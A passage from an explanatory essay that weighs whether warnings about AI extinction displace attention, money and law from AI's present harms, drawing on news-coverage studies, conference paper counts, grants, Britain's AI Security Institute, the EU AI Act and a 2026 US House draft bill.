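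Carbon removal raises the same issue in climate policy. People who expect machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air in 2050 may see less reason to cut emissions now. Evidence about carbon removal would be only a rough guide to AI, since carbon removal addresses one harm, whereas executives promise that AI will help with almost everything.

There is little direct evidence on whether warnings about AI lower concern about present problems, and it comes largely from one team's three experiments. There is even less evidence on promises. Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants headlines about AI's benefits, but their analysis of distraction deals with the extinction headlines. They have published their data, so other researchers can check whether the hopeful headlines changed people's views of immediate harms. Even a clear answer would be limited evidence about promises, because headlines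 that praise what AI can do are different from a promise that AI will fix a problem people already have.

Polls suggest that many Americans see AI's benefits but still worry about its harms. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found people optimistic about scientific advances from AI but concerned that it might take jobs. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, also described both hope and concern. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026, while AI companies were making some of their grandest promises.

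Distrust may have kept those promises from reassuring people. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Promises may be more reassuring to the 24% who do have some trust, or when they come from a doctor or a governor. The polls also do not show how concerned people would have been without the promises.

A suitable experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that AI may soon solve a problem such as homelessness, then ask everyone whether their state should pay for more housing this year, at a stated cost in taxes. If 60% of those not told this supported the spending, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55% among those who were told. Hoes and Gilardi recruited at least as many people in total for their smallest experiment.

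## Whether distant futures displace present-day coverage, money and law

The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that people can worry about extinction and unemployment at the same time. Editors, foundations and legislative committees have less room to attend to both, because their space, money and time are limited. If talk of distant futures displaces anything, the effect should appear in news coverage, grants and laws, which researchers can count.

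### Why a falling share proves little

Extinction can take up a growing share of a newspaper's AI coverage even as the paper runs more stories on other AI topics. Suppose a paper runs 100 stories about AI one year and 200 the next, and those about extinction rise from 10 to 80. A critic could rightly complain that extinction's share had grown from 10% to 40%, and the editor could rightly reply that the number of stories on other AI topics had also grown, from 90 to 120.

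Neither figure shows whether coverage of extinction crowded out other subjects. If the paper would otherwise have run 150 stories on those subjects, extinction coverage displaced 30 of them. But if the paper would have lost interest in AI and run only 100, the excitement about extinction led to 20 more.

Researchers can estimate how many stories extinction coverage displaced by comparing the newspaper with a similar one. Suppose the second paper's editor ignores the extinction warnings, and its other AI stories rise from 90 to 150. That is an increase of 60, compared with 30 at the first paper, which suggests that extinction coverage displaced 30 stories there. The estimate assumes that the two papers would otherwise have changed in the same way, which may be wrong because an editor who ignores extinction may be unusually keen on present harms. Researchers can also compare coverage of present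 harms in the weeks before and after a sudden event, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

A falling share is stronger evidence of displacement when the total cannot grow. If a committee with time for ten hearings gives four to superintelligence, only six remain for everything else.

### An early attempt to check

In 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained that people kept asserting or denying that talk of distant futures distracts from present problems without looking for evidence. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants from the months after that spring's warnings, along with the history of environmentalism.

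He used the search data to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, a typical fluctuation, searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3. The other ten effects were too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero.

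Critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and their organisations kept winning grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 ($114,000 a year) and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Grunewald counted Britain's AI Safety Summit that November as evidence that distant risks do displace present ones, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction.

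He concluded that attention to extinction had not, so far, reduced attention or resources for present harms. He called each piece of evidence weak, and some pieces are weaker than they look. In his search model, he assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of interest, and many people who search for "copyright" are thinking of songs or films rather than AI. The Ford Foundation had supported the Algorithmic Justice League since 2019, so its grants are little evidence of how funders chose between the two causes. A few months is also a short time for a foundation or a legislature to change direction.

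Grunewald was unsure about the comparison with environmentalism. People seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, but perhaps they should, since air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Deaths from air pollution have fallen in richer countries over three decades of growing concern about the climate. As in the newspaper example, we don't know whether they would have fallen faster without that concern.

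### What newspapers have covered

Newspapers now write far more about AI's dangers than they did ten years ago. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk" or "threat" rose from 0.31% of Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, though in some of them the AI and the risk are unrelated. With growth this large, a subject can lose much of its share of these articles and still get more coverage. If present harms had filled all of them in 2016 and only half in 2025, coverage of those harms would still have risen from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles to 3.85%, a twelvefold increase.

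Extinction accounts for a small part of the coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could belong to several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
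| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Allaham and colleagues checked a sample and found that the model had put about 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category. Errors on that scale could change the ranking of the smaller categories, but they are unlikely to have hidden extinction if it had dominated press coverage. The study covers the warnings of 2023 but not those of 2026. It also gives a front-page warning the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and its average over nearly three years can hide a few weeks of heavy extinction coverage.

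Extinction received almost four times as much coverage as AI's environmental harms, which gives some support to critics who say that journalists neglect those harms. But coverage of extinction is unlikely to be the reason, since stories about jobs, elections and privacy took up much more space.

Categories can also hide what a story is about. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same three researchers, found that American outlets on the right covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 24.9% for outlets on the left. Some of the right-wing articles complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Coverage of "discrimination" can therefore grow without more reporting on the people Timnit Gebru worries about.

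Smaller studies also find that journalists concentrate on the present. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more than those about long-term risks after ChatGPT appeared. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that three leading American newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. However, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that journalists had begun to refer more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones, so one reader may think of a robot uprising and another of a wrongful arrest.

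Journalists also had reasons to neglect present harms before extinction became a popular subject. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a British study from 2018 in which nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A newsroom that gets most of its AI stories from press releases is likely to miss harms such as a faulty welfare system, whether or not anyone is talking about superintelligence.

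### What researchers have published

Counts of research papers closely resemble the newspaper example. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences. "Safety" covers work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI, and "ethics" covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
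|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Ethics fell from 90% of the papers in the two fields to 49%, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the number of papers overall roughly tripled. The figures come closest to showing displacement at the seven technical conferences, which exclude the three devoted to ethics. The share of ethics papers there had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

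Silva argues that AI safety has drawn attention away from harm to Black people. The study gives strong evidence that safety researchers neglect the subject. Only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none names a Black community. The count is low partly because Silva normally counts research on social bias in language models as ethics rather than safety. The evidence that safety drew attention away is much weaker, since the number of ethics papers on race grew about as fast as the rest of ethics research.

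Most of the safety papers are not about extinction either. Nearly three-quarters are about studying how models work internally, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risks. A company that sells a chatbot needs it to follow instructions and resist abuse, so much of this research would probably have grown even if nobody had worried about extinction.

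AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other side. They classified only 32 as radical confrontation, so the quarrel common in opinion pieces is rare in the research. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field.

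Separate fields can still compete for the same students, jobs and grants. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the division as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention and funding. Following individual careers would help show whether safety has displaced ethics. If many people who wrote about fairness in 2020 were writing about superintelligence by 2025, that would be better evidence of displacement than any count of papers. If the new safety researchers had come from elsewhere in computer science, ethics would have lost little.

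Research on present harms does seem to have declined inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six American universities, written between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and their attention to bias declined. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

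This fits the displacement claim, but Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives. A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product misleads patients, because the findings could deter customers or attract lawsuits. Alignment research carries less of that risk and can improve the product. The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, although they have no chatbot to sell. One likely reason is that companies keep usage records to themselves, so outside researchers have little to study.

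### Who pays for the work

Müller and Spielkamp's figure of $336 million for AI safety research comes from a 2023 tally of one foundation's grants. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. The figures cover different periods, so comparing them cannot show which cause was attracting more money. But the pledge came after the warnings of extinction had become famous, which suggests that AI's sudden prominence brought in money for both causes.

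Müller and Spielkamp also point to grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on aligning superhuman AI, and to Britain's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists support. They worry that if long-term research takes much of the alignment money, funders will neglect more immediate dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. That worry is reasonable for money already set aside for alignment, but it is harder to say what a government would have funded if it had never heard of superintelligence. It might have paid people to inspect welfare software, or bought more computers.

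A funder's own records could show better than national totals whether money for AI safety displaces money for present-day problems. Suppose a foundation makes 20 grants a year, and its first five grants for AI safety push five projects on discrimination just below the funding cutoff. Its ranked list of applications would show exactly which projects it gave up.

### The British institute that dropped bias

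In Britain, a public body did stop focusing on a present harm, biased AI outputs. The government created its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute's early plans included testing models for bias as well as dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities became serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

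The new remit is narrower, but it still covers some present harms, since criminals already use AI for fraud and to make images of child abuse. The timing also suggests a diplomatic motive, which would not require any minister to fear extinction. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, and the Trump administration was attacking work on AI bias as ideological. If the British government wanted American goodwill, it had reason to drop the subject of bias.

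Fear of catastrophe may still have helped end the institute's work on bias. That fear was a large part of the reason for creating the institute, and officials could present the bias work as a sideline that a more serious body should give up. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators kept their powers over discrimination, but those powers would make up for any loss to the public only if somebody took over testing models for bias.

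AI companies make a similar distinction in the frameworks that set out when they must hold back a model or add safeguards. According to Silva, most of these frameworks have thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for discrimination. The exceptions include Cohere and NVIDIA, whose framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale". Their frameworks show that concern about catastrophe does not force a company to leave discrimination out.

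### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, as a law about particular uses of AI. The version adopted in 2024 bans some uses, such as social scoring, and regulates others, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires people to disclose deepfakes. During the negotiations, legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Growing concern about advanced AI therefore added rules to the law without replacing those on present harms.

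Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more research into the harm they were accused of. AI companies, in this account, instead point to an even greater future danger, which makes today's harm look small and presents them as the only people who can control that danger. In September 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

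The order of events fits the theory but does not show that one caused the other. France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules late in 2023, because they worried about European start-ups. They objected mainly to the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the law most relevant to catastrophe. If officials had been using extinction as an excuse to neglect discrimination, one would expect them to defend that part most firmly.

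Later events are better evidence for displacement. Duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed delaying many of the rules on high-risk uses, including hiring and policing, by up to 16 months. People who face discrimination would wait longer for protection, while the rules on powerful models stayed in force. But the Commission said it proposed the delay because technical standards were not ready and it wanted to reduce burdens on business. A rule that applies to every employer with screening software also has many more opponents than one that applies to a few model developers.

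### What Congress might trade away

In the United States, people worried about catastrophe could knowingly trade away other protections. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft focuses mainly on model safety and AI's effects on workers, and it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

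In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of a professional association for privacy specialists, writes that the House draft, like the work of state legislators, concentrates on catastrophic risk, with a few other ideas "sprinkled in". This supports the distraction argument, at least on lawmakers' priorities. But the other ideas are not trivial. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists provisions on fraud, cybersecurity, AI education, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres.

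Much depends on which state laws would disappear, and three laws on the most advanced models are among those most clearly at risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft closely follows the approach of California, New York and Illinois, though the Illinois bill was still awaiting signature. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. To that extent, the draft would replace state rules on catastrophe with federal ones.

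It would not override state laws that apply after a system is deployed, or laws of general application. State rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots would therefore survive, according to the same law firm's briefing, *US Federal*. But the wording could reach other state laws that impose duties on developers, some of which might protect people from ordinary harms. In April, policy analysts had warned that federal law could set a maximum standard instead of a minimum, weakening protections for workers and consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

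Anthropic has openly described such an exchange. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The company's draft bill, from October, paired rules on catastrophic risk with wording that would override some state laws. If Congress accepted that bargain and it overrode a state law against biased software, the deal would have displaced a present-day protection. The negotiators would have made that trade because they valued protection from catastrophe more, not because they had forgotten about bias.

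Not everyone who takes catastrophe seriously accepts such a trade-off. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock calls the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI. But he concludes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides too many state laws.

### Why rules on present harms might be weak anyway

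Lawmakers have often dealt with both kinds of danger at about the same time. In September 2025 California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from advanced models, and two weeks later he signed one requiring safeguards on companion chatbots. In the same session the legislature passed a rule on who is responsible for what autonomous AI does. Congress had made it a crime that May to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Candidates in the November 2026 midterms campaigned on jobs, utility bills and children's safety, weeks after that September's warnings of extinction. These were campaign promises rather than laws, but the warnings had clearly not displaced present-day concerns in politics.

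California has a good deal of law on both catastrophic risks and present harms from AI, while Congress, by the summer of 2026, had passed little on either. This suggests that a legislature's general willingness to regulate matters more than which danger its members talk about. If fear of extinction were the main obstacle to other rules, the places with the most law on catastrophe would tend to have the least on present harms.

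The federal government's resistance to regulation is a strong rival explanation. In 2025 the Trump administration failed to get an override of state AI laws into two pieces of legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast. Bullock writes that the administration was trying to block state safety laws while it dismissed AI's dangers to national security, and that its attitude shifted only after Anthropic announced the Mythos model in April 2026. So the wish to override state laws cannot have come from fear of catastrophe. The White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies in June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order, which contained both protections against bias and requirements to report safety tests.

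Industry lobbying explains other cases. In 2025 Colorado postponed its law against discrimination by AI after businesses objected to its cost and complexity. As in Europe, rules on hiring or lending have far more opponents than rules on the most advanced models, and some developers of those models say they want them regulated. So legislators could find it easier to pass a law on catastrophic risks even if they thought discrimination was just as important.

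Competition with China is a plausible reason to avoid slowing the companies that build models, but a poor one for tolerating sexual deepfakes or chatbots that harm children, since banning those would hardly help a Chinese laboratory catch up. The House draft fits this distinction because it restricts state laws on development but leaves many laws on use in place. Competition explains less about Colorado, where most of the affected businesses used AI rather than built it.

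Disbelief in AI can also weaken rules, because people who expect the bubble to burst, as Transformer says many left-wing intellectuals do, see little need for them. These explanations can overlap, since a company can use talk of extinction as a lobbying tactic. To separate them, researchers could follow a single provision through the drafts of a bill. If negotiators removed a rule against biased hiring software in return for stricter tests of advanced models, concern about catastrophe displaced it. If they removed it after employers complained, without gaining another rule in return, lobbying is the better explanation.

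### Will AI pay back its emissions?

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has made a more careful version of Eric Schmidt's claim that AI will solve climate change. Müller and Spielkamp report that in a 2025 interview he accepted that AI would need a lot of energy, but said that its benefits for the climate alone were "going to far outweigh the energy costs".

Even if he is right about the total, the timing still matters. Suppose data centres add 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. After ten years, AI helps to invent technology that saves 500 million tonnes a year, while the data centres continue to emit as before. By then they have added 2,000 million tonnes, and the net saving is 300 million a year, so breaking even takes almost seven more years. If the invention arrives after 15 years instead of ten, breaking even takes until year 25, and if it never arrives, the extra emissions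 keep accumulating.

The promise is also a poor argument against regulating data centres. A model that can design a better battery can do so on electricity from wind or nuclear power. A rule requiring clean electricity would avoid much of the early pollution and keep the later benefit. The rule would involve a trade-off only if it slowed AI's development enough to delay the invention, and anyone who argues that it would should estimate the delay.

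Kayser-Bril cites the hyperloop as a precedent for using a promised technology to stop an existing one. In this account, Elon Musk promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only in theory, to stop California's planned high-speed railway, and succeeded. But California later started building the railway, and its long delays had other causes too, including trouble buying land and finding money. The example shows how someone might use a promise to prevent action, but it is weak evidence that such promises work.

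The energy-efficiency provisions in the House draft suggest that at least some legislators are not waiting for Hassabis's forecast to come true, and his remark is not evidence that any official has relaxed a rule on data centres. Even if he is right, the costs and benefits will fall on different people. Lower emissions would help the whole world, probably years from now, while a family near a data centre may already be paying a higher electricity bill.
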